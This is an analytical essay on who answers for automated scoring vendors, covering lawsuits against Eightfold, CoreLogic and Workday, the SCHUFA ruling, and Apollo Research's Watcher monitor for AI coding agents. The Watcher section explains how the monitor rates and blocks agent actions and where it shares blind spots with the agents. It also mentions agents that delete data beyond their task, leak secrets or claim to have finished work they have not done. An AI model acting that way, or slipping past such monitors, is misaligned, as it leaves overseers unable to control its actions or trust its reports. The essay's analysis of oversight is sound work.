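Erin Kistler has about 19 years' experience in product and project management. Since 2022 she has applied to companies such as PayPal, Microsoft and Netflix that use Eightfold AI, a vendor that scores how well an applicant matches a job. None of her applications through Eightfold led to an interview. She and Sruti Bhaumik, a project manager, sued Eightfold in a California state court on 20 January 2026, and the case later moved to federal court.

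Kistler and Bhaumik argue that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports and that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, so it should have followed the Act's rules on disclosure, certification and disputes. They do not have to show that its model discriminates or that their scores were wrong. If they are right, many AI vendors would owe duties directly to the people they score.

#### What Eightfold's system does

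According to the complaint, which draws on Eightfold's publications, the system first uses a language model to compare an applicant's experience with the job. It then calculates features such as overlap in skills, career progression, and similarity to high-performing employees and the hiring manager. A final model combines these features into a score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5. Eightfold trained that model on tens of millions of past pairings of a candidate and a position with known outcomes.

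Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold supplements applications with data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and keeps applicants' data to use in later evaluations. They say employers typically review only highly ranked candidates, and that applicants have no real chance to see or dispute the result. Eightfold has more than 100 customers, so it could score the same applicant for several companies.

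Eightfold denies scraping social media, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*. Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* quotes the company as saying its platform works on data "intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers".

#### Software maker or reporting agency?

The Act defines a consumer report broadly, to include any communication by a consumer reporting agency that bears on someone's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living", if a company uses or expects to use it to help decide whether that person is eligible for a job. A score that predicts how well someone will do at work could easily fit that description.

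It is harder to decide whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency. Such an agency regularly assembles or evaluates information on people to supply reports to third parties. In its April 2026 motion, Eightfold described itself as a maker of software that employers build into their own personnel systems for internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In its July brief, Eightfold added that it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports. It argued that the Act "does not cover every party or software that touches consumer information", as quoted in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

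A company that sells a spreadsheet is not a reporting agency just because an employer uses it to rank applicants. A company that gathers information about an applicant from several places and sends an employer a rating looks much more like one. Eightfold may fall between these two cases if its information about the applicant comes only from the application, but the model that evaluates that information is built from data on many other people.

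A 2024 CFPB circular would have favoured the applicants. It concluded that a company could be assembling or evaluating consumer information if it collected people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers, or if its scores drew on data from public sources or from employers other than the one receiving the report. By that standard, Eightfold's statement that its data come from customers is not a complete defence, because one customer's data may affect the scores Eightfold gives another. The pymetrics models, which also drew on the vendor's own database, might have met the standard too.

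The Trump administration withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to FindLaw. The withdrawal removed a federal agency's support for the applicants' reading but left the Act unchanged. Kistler and Bhaumik still cite the circular, along with a 2013 FTC statement that the Act applies to background screening through mobile apps. They argue that the law has no exemption for AI.

National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) raises another possible defence, the Act's exemption for information solely about transactions or experiences between a person and the company making the report. The exemption would fit an employer describing its own worker better than a vendor predicting how a stranger will perform, and it would be hard to apply if the vendor used data from anywhere else.

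The TechTarget opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle the matter, and that using decades-old reporting law would stretch developers' responsibility too far. The law's age is a weak objection, since its sponsors were already worried about computerised files in 1970. The stronger objection is that many of its duties assume a stored record about a person, which some AI vendors may not keep.

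#### Damages and the state of the case

For a wilful violation, the Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of financial loss, or $10 million to $100 million for a class of 100,000. Applicants might not get that money even if they won the argument about scope. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company does not recklessly violate the Act if it follows a mistaken but objectively reasonable reading of it. Eightfold could argue that its reading was reasonable because courts had not settled the question and the CFPB had withdrawn its guidance. Applicants who proved only carelessness would have to show actual losses, which is difficult when they don't know whether a better score would have led to a job.

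The Supreme Court's ruling on concrete harm could also affect Kistler and Bhaumik's claims against Eightfold. They allege that Eightfold sent its assessments to employers, which puts them in a similar position to the 1,853 people whose alerts reached creditors. Their complaints about missing notices are closer to the format claims that the Court rejected for almost everyone.

On 1 October 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still listed the case among those testing how far vendors' liability extends. Eightfold has asked the judge to dismiss it. If the judge refuses, Kistler and Bhaumik will still have to prove what data the company used.

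### Errors with no source record

Even if the Act covers AI scores, its dispute procedure would help with some errors much more than others. Suppose an applicant has nine years' experience but the vendor's system reads her CV as showing nine months. She can point to the mistake, send evidence and ask the vendor to score her again, much as she would to correct a debt listed wrongly on a credit report.

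Now suppose the system reads her CV correctly and infers that she is an introvert. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), "introvert" is one of the labels Eightfold gives applicants. No furnisher has a record of her introversion to check. The vendor could investigate by rerunning the model, but the same CV would probably produce the same label.

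The rule about unverifiable information does not solve this problem. Nobody can verify how well an applicant would have done in a job she did not get, so the rule, applied strictly, could require the vendor to delete every such prediction that someone disputes. A court may be reluctant to go that far. It could instead treat a prediction as an opinion and let people dispute only the facts behind it. A vendor could then draw an absurd conclusion from accurate facts and owe no correction.

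Applicants may also have difficulty seeing the score. The Act's general right to see one's file does not cover "risk scores or predictors", although other provisions give people access to their credit scores. The employment rules might give an applicant better access. If the score is itself a consumer report, the employer has to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it.

The procedure also checks the facts in one person's file at a time, so it could not have exposed Equifax's coding error, which left those facts unchanged. Similarly, if an AI model gives too much weight to career breaks, 1,000 applicants could each dispute their score and each be told that their employment dates are accurate. Somebody would have to compare the cases to find the problem. The Act's requirement for reasonable procedures might oblige a vendor to do this, but the duty to investigate a single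 dispute does not clearly do so.

Quick correction matters more for jobs than for many loans. A corrected credit report still helps with the next loan, but a correction after 30 days may come too late for a vacancy. Eightfold describes its score as a match with a particular job, not a general rating of the candidate, so a correction helps with later applications only if the error was in data or a model that the vendor uses again.

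Employers are also less separate from the vendor than banks are from credit bureaus. A bank that buys a standard credit report usually has little influence over its contents. An Eightfold customer specifies the job, and the system may compare applicants with that customer's best employees and hiring managers. The employer then supplies part of the basis for the score and also acts on it, so it resembles a furnisher as well as a user. If an applicant disputes the result, the vendor may have to check it with the employer that is about to reject the applicant.

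## What changes when the vendor monitors AI agents?

Credit bureaus and hiring vendors judge people, but a newer kind of vendor judges the AI agents that companies use to write code and run computer systems. An agent may edit files, run commands and change live services for hours at a time. A programmer can approve each risky step, but this stops working when a company runs hundreds of agents, because there are too many steps for people to review, as Apollo Research argued in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026). If the programmer approves everything in advance instead, an agent can delete a database or publish a password before anyone notices.

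Apollo Research, which also tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, offers a monitoring service called Watcher. According to the company's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, Watcher monitors trillions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) each month for start-ups and multinational companies.

The companies that make the agents offer their own checks. With OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second agent decides on requests that would otherwise wait for a person, such as those for network access. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar feature called auto mode. Apollo Research's *Watcher*, a technical guide, gives several reasons to buy an outside monitor anyway. A client can apply one set of rules to agents from different companies, and its security staff can see what all the agents are doing. Administrators can lock settings that individual programmers would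 otherwise control. The monitor can also use a different company's model, which may help it notice mistakes that the agent's model would miss.

### From a proposed action to a block

Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* gives average figures from the company's own use. At those rates, if a client's agents proposed 1,000 actions, fixed rules would settle about 550 immediately, for example by approving an action that only reads a file. A fast, cheap language model would check the other 450 and approve all but about 60. A more capable model would score those 60 from 1 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic for the organisation). Fewer than one of the 1,000 actions would lead to a block or a question to the programmer.

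According to Apollo Research's *Blocking and trailing review*, a client can also run Watcher in an "observe" mode, which records what Watcher would have decided but lets the agent carry on. A separate review examines whole sessions afterwards for problems that no single action reveals, such as an agent claiming to have finished work it hasn't done.

### Who decides what is dangerous?

Apollo wrote the list of 13 dangers that Watcher is meant to block. They include leaks of private data, deletions that go beyond the task, and payments or messages to outsiders. Apollo left out problems that can wait for a later check, such as most security flaws in new code, because blocking takes time.

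Apollo also wrote the severity scale. It defines severity as the loss of control that an action causes or reveals, so an action can score highly because it suggests the agent no longer follows its user's wishes, even if the immediate damage is small. The model's score depends on whether the user authorised the action, how many people it affects and whether it can be reversed. Watcher never blocks actions that score 1 to 3 and should always block those that score 9 or 10, such as permanently destroying a company's live data. Clients can choose a threshold in between. The default is 6, and Apollo expects its defaults to be "completely sufficient" for many users.

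Moving the threshold cannot change how the scale ranks harms. On Apollo's scale, deleting files outside the task scores about 4, while breaking colleagues' software until someone reverses the change scores about 6. A small research group might mind the lost files more, and would then have to write its own rule about deletions or set a separate threshold for the tool involved.

The client supplies the facts that the scale depends on, such as which code is private, which systems are live and what software the agents may install. Apollo Research's *Watcher*, an overview for buyers, describes security staff setting firm limits and programmers adjusting the rest. Apollo can also update the built-in defaults, which changes the rules for every client still using them.

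Suppose a programmer tells an agent to clear out old test data, and the agent proposes to delete a database. The vendor has decided that an unauthorised deletion is dangerous. The client has listed which databases are live, the programmer's instruction determines what the agent may delete, and a language model interprets all of this. If Watcher wrongly blocks the deletion, the fault could lie with the vendor's scale, an outdated list, a vague instruction or the model's reading of them. The client can look for the cause in the stored session, score and explanation, whereas a rejected job applicant rarely has such records to check.

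Apollo's pages conflict on how much more a client can change. The technical guide describes a panel where clients can rewrite the monitoring models' instructions and choose the models. According to Apollo Research's *Organization settings*, however, blocking always uses the vendor's managed monitors, and clients cannot choose the models through the settings they distribute to programmers. The pages may describe different versions of the product. Which version is current matters because a client that cannot change the instructions can hardly be held accountable for how those instructions define a danger.

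### What the published test measured

Apollo reports that Watcher's default version caught 92.9% of actions with a severity of 8 to 10, including every action at 9 or 10. It blocked none of the harmless actions (severity 1 to 3). A cheaper version caught 88.4% and blocked fewer than 1% of the harmless ones.

These figures come from the vendor's own synthetic test data of 1,965 actions from 900 sessions. Apollo took real sessions, mostly or partly its own, and inserted failures of a chosen severity. A researcher labelled more than 100 actions by hand, and Apollo then used language models to label thousands more in the same way. The test therefore measures how closely Watcher agrees with Apollo's view of severity, much as Gaggle's tests measured agreement with its own staff. Apollo also used its evaluations to choose the models and thresholds, so the results may overstate how well the final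 version performs.

The headline figures leave out actions scored 4 to 7, the range that includes the default threshold and where clients are most likely to disagree. The tested product also differed slightly from the current one. It used GPT-5.6 Luna for the first check, while Apollo Research's *Security* documentation page lists the newer GPT-6 Luna.

A client would also want to know what share of blocks are justified, which depends on how often agents do something dangerous. Suppose 100 out of a million actions are severe. Watcher would catch about 93 of them. If it blocked 1,000 actions in total, the upper limit of Apollo's figure for everyday use, fewer than one block in ten would stop a severe action. The other blocks could be moderately harmful actions or false positives, and the published figures do not show how many are of each kind.

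### The programmer behind the agent

When Watcher wrongly flags an agent's action, the direct harm is usually a short delay. That is much less than a student in Lawrence, a rejected tenant or someone who loses a job may suffer. But Watcher also records the programmer the agent works for.

Each record includes the programmer's identity and the full conversation with the agent. Watcher does not record the screen or keystrokes. It keeps session content indefinitely unless the client sets a limit of between 7 and 365 days. Even after a client deletes a session's content, Watcher keeps the session's grades and explanations, which can include sensitive excerpts.

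Watcher lets administrators read everyone's sessions by default, while ordinary members see only their own. An optional setting requires administrators to request access to a session, but reviewers can approve their own requests. Watcher also logs who reads another person's session.

A flag on an agent can easily lead an employer to blame the programmer using it. By default, Watcher flags any session with a score of 7 or more, and it can send the security team an alert that names the user. A manager who sees ten flagged sessions under one name might conclude that the programmer is careless, when the programmer may just have had the riskiest tasks.

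Programmers can quickly appeal many blocks. When Watcher refers an action to them, they see the score and an explanation and can approve the action immediately. When Watcher denies an action outright, it gives the agent the reason so it can try another approach. After two such denials in a row, Watcher refers the next action it would otherwise deny to the programmer. Programmers can't override denials under the client's fixed rules and have to get the rule changed instead.

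A flag on a whole session is harder to challenge. Programmers can read their own sessions and ask for a more thorough review, but asking again about an unchanged session returns the same review. The documentation describes no procedure for disputing the finding or adding an explanation to it. Programmers also rely on their employer to tell them about the monitoring, because administrators can install Watcher on staff computers centrally. Before installation, an employer could tell programmers what Watcher records, who can read those records and whether the employer will use flags to assess their work.

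### A blind spot that every client shares

A missed danger matters more here than a false positive, because a leaked secret or a destroyed database may be impossible to recover. The formula for thresholds therefore implies that a client should accept many unnecessary interruptions to prevent one serious loss. The practical limit is that programmers who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

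Clients of one monitoring vendor often also use the same few agents. If a new version of an agent starts taking a harmful action that the shared monitor does not recognise, every client running that agent is exposed at once.

Using several models may not remove such a blind spot, because the models may share it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether language models judge similar models more generously. They first needed a measure of similarity that did not simply reward two models for both being accurate:

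similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two monitors each make the right yes-or-no judgment 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they agree in 82%. If they actually agree in 95%, their similarity is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. They are then both wrong in 7.5% of cases instead of 1%, and the second monitor repeats three-quarters of the first one's mistakes. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is and which wrong answer it prefers.

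The study used 8,707 difficult questions from 14 subject areas. Thirty-nine models answered each question twice, once as multiple choice and once as free text. The multiple-choice answers showed how similar the models were. Nine models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. The more similar models might also have been more accurate, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine.

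Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. This agrees with the correlated errors that Kim and colleagues found. The study does not prove that similarity causes the generous marks, and it tested models that are now old on exam questions. Judging whether an answer is correct also differs from judging whether an action is dangerous. Still, the study gives clients a reason to ask whether a monitor tends to misjudge the same cases as the agent, as well as how accurate the monitor is.

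The question applies to Watcher's default setup. Its first check uses an OpenAI model and its second an Anthropic model. Watcher monitors both companies' coding agents, so one of the two models will often come from the same company as the agent. Apollo recommends mixing models because it has found they have different blind spots, but a client would need test results for each pairing of agent and monitor to know how much mixing helps.

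### When the vendor also evaluates AI companies

Apollo Research sells a monitor for AI agents and evaluates the companies that make them. According to *About Apollo*, it runs evaluations for all the major AI laboratories and advises governments. In September 2026, it spent three days testing a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage.

These roles could bias Apollo's work in different directions, and there is no reason to expect the biases to cancel out. Apollo generally asks the companies it works for to pay a market rate, and it needs their permission to test unreleased models, so it has reasons to avoid offending them. It also has a reason to emphasise danger, because frightened customers are more likely to buy a monitor. Apollo has also tested Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review, which both overlap with Watcher. A harsh assessment of either could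 win Apollo customers, but it could also strain Apollo's work with both companies to make Watcher compatible with their products.

Combining the roles also has advantages. Staff who test unreleased models may learn about a new kind of failure before clients encounter it, and monitoring shows whether the failures found in tests occur in ordinary use. But a client that chooses an agent because of Apollo's evaluation and then buys Apollo's monitor relies on one organisation's idea of danger both to choose the agent and to monitor it.

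Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research refuses payment that depends on its findings and takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Employees with a financial interest in a company cannot take part in evaluating it. These rules address financial ties to the evaluated company, but not Apollo's own interest in selling Watcher.

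Two months later, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and had raised money from investors. It set up a separate product team and reserved board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. These directors have the authority to object from inside the company, but outsiders cannot tell from this structure alone whether a particular evaluation affected sales or sales affected the evaluation.

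A new project tests Apollo's independence more directly. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Nightingale researchers said the limits on access could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Apollo publicly criticised a company it depends on, but it could not obtain the access it wanted.

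Transluce is in the same position as Apollo. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar six-week project, and it also offers Docent, a product for analysing agents' behaviour. The think tank AVERI chose a different model. Its founder, Miles Brundage, wants AI companies to undergo rigorous outside audits but does not want AVERI to conduct them or seek corporate customers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers freedom from conflicts of interest part of what makes outside evaluations legitimate. By that standard, a monitoring vendor should at least disclose its product interests in each evaluation, and someone without a competing product should assess the AI companies' own monitors.

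### Sharing incidents without sharing everything

The best argument for a shared monitoring vendor is that it can learn from serious failures that any one client rarely sees. Suppose a particular failure occurs once in ten million actions. A client whose agents take a million actions a month would see it about once every ten months. A vendor with 100 such clients could see about ten cases a month, and could warn the other clients after the first. Apollo says it has analysed tens of thousands of real sessions, identified more than 40 recurring kinds of failure and tuned Watcher's defaults to them.

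Clients have good reasons not to share their sessions, which can contain source code, customer data and passwords. Watcher lets them keep everything on their own servers, in which case it sends Apollo no usage data. This protects confidentiality, but it also means Apollo does not automatically learn when Watcher misses a danger or a programmer overrules a false positive, so the same mistake can continue at other clients. *Apollo's product vision* (Apollo Research, 2026) invites organisations with many agent logs to work with the company, so Apollo recognises the value of such data, but an invitation will not reach every client that has an incident.

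A contract could instead require clients to report serious misses and repeated false positives on a short standard form that leaves out the underlying session. The form might record the kind of action, the score, the harm and what the reviewer decided. The vendor could check the report, add a similar case to its tests and tell the other clients what had changed. Without that check, a mistaken report could make the monitor block the same harmless action for every client, as a wrong label in GIFCT's database can lead several platforms to remove the same post.

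There is also a case for sharing incidents beyond one vendor's clients. Apollo Research's *Our Current Policy Positions* supports connecting evaluation results to incident databases, partly so that governments can see which tests work. A vendor has a commercial reason to withhold its best examples, because they make its monitor better than its rivals'. If vendors shared incident reports but kept their own models and severity scales, every vendor's clients could learn of a danger that one vendor discovered without all having to accept the same judgment of how serious it was.

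## Who is legally responsible, the vendor or the client?

Sharing incident reports can help vendors improve their systems, but it does not compensate someone who has already lost a flat or a job because of a flag. To win compensation, that person usually has to show which company made the decision. Courts have given three answers: the client decided, the vendor decided on the client's behalf, or the vendor's score was already the decision.

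### The client decided: CoreLogic and the landlord

In 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo with a traumatic brain injury. His mother, Carmen, rented a one-bedroom flat in Windham, Connecticut, and in April 2016 she asked to move to a larger one in the same building so that he could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, checked his background with CrimSAFE, a tenant-screening product from the vendor CoreLogic. The report read "Record(s) Found", and WinnResidential refused him.

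In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit describes how CrimSAFE searches a database of criminal records from more than 800 jurisdictions. CoreLogic sorts the records into crimes against property, persons and society, with narrower categories under each. The landlord chooses which types of offence matter, whether charges count as well as convictions, and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges.

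The landlord also decides what its staff can see. By default, every user gets the full record. WinnResidential hid the details from staff at the building because it feared that leasing commissions would influence them, so those staff learned only whether CrimSAFE had found something.

The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. The report included an instruction to staff to "verify the applicability of these records to your applicant", but the leasing agent, who could not see the record, told Carmen Arroyo only that the application had failed. She did not learn about the charge until December. The Pennsylvania court told her in April 2017 that the charge no longer stood, and WinnResidential let Mikhail move in that June, 14 months after refusing him.

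By then she had complained to a state human rights commission. WinnResidential told the commission that it did not know the facts behind the criminal background findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. Yet according to its own refusal letter, which never reached the Arroyos, CoreLogic had not made the decision.

#### The mother's request for the file

Carmen Arroyo also asked CoreLogic for her son's file. She was his conservator, meaning a court had put her in charge of his affairs. In June 2016 she sent an incomplete form with a copy of her court certificate. The certificate was valid only with an impressed seal, which did not show on the copy. CoreLogic wrote to her, but the letter came back undelivered.

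When she called in September, CoreLogic told her she needed a power of attorney from Mikhail, which he could not legally give because of his injury. CoreLogic's lawyers reviewed the matter in November and agreed to accept the certificate if the seal was visible. She sent another copy, again without a visible seal, and did not respond to three calls about it.

The trial judge found that CoreLogic had broken the FCRA by demanding for months a document that was impossible to provide, and awarded $1,000 plus punitive damages. The appeals court reversed the ruling because she had not sent a valid certificate even after learning what CoreLogic needed. But it accepted that receiving the file late could cause real harm, since an earlier file would have let her deal with the shoplifting charge sooner.

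#### Why the court cleared the vendor

The Arroyos' main claim was under the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits anyone from denying a home or making it unavailable because of characteristics such as race or national origin. Carmen Arroyo argued that refusing tenants over criminal records disproportionately excludes Hispanic applicants. This kind of claim, called disparate impact, does not require proof of intent to discriminate.

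The trial judge held that the Act did not apply to CoreLogic. The appeals court disagreed, because the Act covers anyone who makes housing unavailable, and that can include banks, local governments and estate agents. A screening vendor could therefore be liable, but only if it directly caused the refusal.

The court decided that CoreLogic had not directly caused Mikhail to lose the flat. It asked whether the harm followed immediately from the vendor's conduct, with no step in between. After CoreLogic supplied CrimSAFE, WinnResidential chose which records counted, restricted what its staff could see and decided on the application. It was not enough that CoreLogic could have foreseen that some landlords would refuse people with criminal records.

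Arroyo compared the case to one in which a biased supervisor made false complaints that led a senior manager to dismiss an employee. In that case, the Supreme Court held that the employer could be liable even though the manager was not biased. The appeals court replied that this reasoning applies when the decision-maker is a "mere conduit" for someone else's bias. CoreLogic had supplied accurate information, and it was WinnResidential's policy to refuse people because of it.

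Arroyo also argued that CoreLogic could have excluded old records and charges without convictions from CrimSAFE. This argument concerns a shared vendor most directly, because the change would have affected the results for every landlord at once. The court answered that federal law allows companies to report charges less than seven years old, and that making vendors liable for providing lawful information would extend the Act too far.

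On these facts, the court was right to hold WinnResidential's choices against the landlord. CrimSAFE reported the charge only because WinnResidential had asked for such records, and only WinnResidential's decision to hide the details kept the leasing agent from checking it. But the court gave more weight to how much control WinnResidential had than to how little it used. Under that reasoning, a landlord that accepts every result without question can still protect its vendor from liability by keeping the formal right to disagree.

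The court held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, which had helped the Arroyos and sued alongside them, could not sue merely because it had spent money investigating and opposing CoreLogic's practices. The Center's claim about Black applicants therefore failed too, since the Arroyos are not African American and could not bring it themselves. The ruling makes shared systems harder to challenge, because an organisation that helps many tenants is more likely than any one of them to notice a pattern.

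WinnResidential had already settled, so the court did not decide whether its screening policy was lawful.

### The vendor acted for the client: *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 but not any employers, as Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent*. The federal laws he relies on mainly bind employers, and Workday argued that a software vendor is not one. But the laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer.

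In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) to continue. Her order held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. It makes no difference whether a person or software performs that function.

Lin had asked Workday to consider a vendor that sells a tool knowing, but not telling its clients, that it screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. Lin concluded that the law includes the word "agent" to close such gaps.

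She also said that a vendor is not an employer's agent if its software takes no part in deciding whom to hire. For example, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and then rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not its agent. Neither is an email provider whose service delivers the rejection. Workday differed because, according to Mobley, its software recommended some candidates and rejected others.

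Lin had to assume at this stage that Mobley's factual allegations were true. Mobley said he had applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and been rejected at 1:50 a.m., which suggested that no person had read the application. Lin allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed but dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. She also rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, since it did not find candidates for employers.

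#### From one applicant to thousands

In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard he had to meet a "low bar". Workday can ask the court to split up the group once both sides have gathered evidence.

Applicants can join *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, did not recommend them, and either sent that result to the employer or rejected them automatically. The court excluded anyone screened only on criteria the employer chose, because Workday would then be no different from a company that makes spreadsheet software.

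Workday argued that the applicants had too little in common because employers could turn the features off or give them different weight. Lin treated the AI system as a "unified policy" that could have put all the applicants at a disadvantage, whatever each employer did next. On this view, the harm is having to compete on unequal terms, so an applicant can ask the court to stop the practice without proving they would have got the job. Claims for money may still depend on each person's qualifications.

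In July 2025, Lin added two features made by HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired, to the case, although Workday had argued that they were a separate product on a separate platform. Chang concludes that a vendor's liability depends on what its software does in the hiring process, regardless of its brand or code.

#### The rulings of 2026

According to Bussing in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, a ruling in March 2026 attracted much comment but changed little. A more important ruling followed on 22 June, when Lin let the applicants add claims under California's anti-discrimination law. Workday had objected that the law could not cover people outside California who applied for jobs elsewhere. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Lin held that it could because Workday allegedly designs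 and operates the tools from its California headquarters.

If that ruling stands, one state's law could govern a vendor's judgments about applicants across the country. Otherwise, applicants to a hundred employers might have to rely on the laws of many different states.

The June ruling also revived a disability claim by an applicant with asthma and a history of cancer. She alleges that Workday's software screened her out because of patterns linked to medical leave and treatment, HR Dive reported. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment as an example. Workday calls the claims false and says its tools look only at job qualifications and make no hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else".

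In July, Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. As a result, the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from her court, may not consider that question for some time.

In its November filings, Workday asks Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the applicants' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday sees no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those 15,000. It also reports that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the available data did not include it.

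The applicants will also have to do without Workday's own bias-testing data. A magistrate judge ruled that the data is privileged, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. No court has yet decided whether Workday was the employers' agent or whether its software discriminated against anyone.

#### Is a vendor really an agent?

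Chang defends Lin's approach using the traditional American law of agency. Under that law, a vendor becomes an employer's agent if both agree that the vendor will act on the employer's behalf and under the employer's control. Control is difficult to establish because an employer usually cannot inspect the vendor's model or direct how it scores each applicant. Chang answers that the right to control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. An employer can switch off a feature, change its settings, overrule a result or cancel the contract.

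Chang then proposes that liability should depend on how much weight the vendor's output carries in practice. If recruiters almost never overrule a recommendation, the vendor has in effect made the decision and should be liable for it. If they treat the recommendation as one consideration among several, the vendor is not an agent. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download would not be an agent either, because no employer has delegated anything to it.

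Workday's main legal objection relies on a 1993 Ninth Circuit decision that individual supervisors are not personally liable as their employer's agents. The company argues that the word "agent" only makes employers responsible for what their agents do. Lin replied that the earlier court wanted to protect individuals with limited resources, and that employers can control a supervisor much more closely than a vendor. The Ninth Circuit has not said whether it agrees with Lin.

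That reply is in tension with Chang's argument. Lin justifies separate liability for vendors partly because clients do not tightly control them, while Chang says clients control them enough to make them agents. Both can be right, because a client can have the right to intervene without supervising the work. But customers can cancel their contracts with almost any supplier, so Chang's test of control excludes very few companies. Chang's argument therefore has to depend mainly on how much weight the vendor's recommendation carries.

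Agents also normally owe loyalty to the party they act for. This duty fits a recruiter working for one company more easily than a vendor that scores the same applicant for several competing employers. Such a vendor looks more like the supplier of a standard product, and a court might find it strange to call the vendor every customer's agent.

Political changes are a weaker objection. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which had supported Mobley's theory in court, withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025. The Supreme Court had also stopped courts from deferring to federal agencies' readings of unclear laws. Chang points out that Lin's order relied on the statutes' wording and earlier court decisions, so it does not depend on the EEOC's support.

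Chang also notes that California adopted rules in October 2025 that define agents to include those who perform an employer's traditional functions through automated systems. Chang treats the agreement between Lin, the state's regulators and Mobley's lawyers as strong evidence that the theory is sound. The agreement is weaker evidence than Chang suggests, because the regulators finished their rules after Lin's order and the lawyers were writing for Lin to read. The rules still matter in their own right to employers and vendors in California.

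Even if higher courts accept the theory, the applicants could lose much of its benefit. Workday argues that recruiters' decisions vary so much that a court would have to examine agency one job at a time. An applicant rejected by 100 employers might then have to prove 100 separate delegations, even though one vendor produced all the scores.

### The score was the decision: SCHUFA

The EU's Court of Justice approached the question differently in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score and demanded that it delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details and weightings as a trade secret. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

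Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that calculating a score only prepares for a decision. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a client "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into, continue or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

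The judges worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The borrower could not then use the rules on automated decisions to make SCHUFA explain its score. The lender would have to explain it instead, but generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. This resembles Lin's example of the historically Black colleges, where the company with the legal duty lacks the relevant knowledge, which the other company has.

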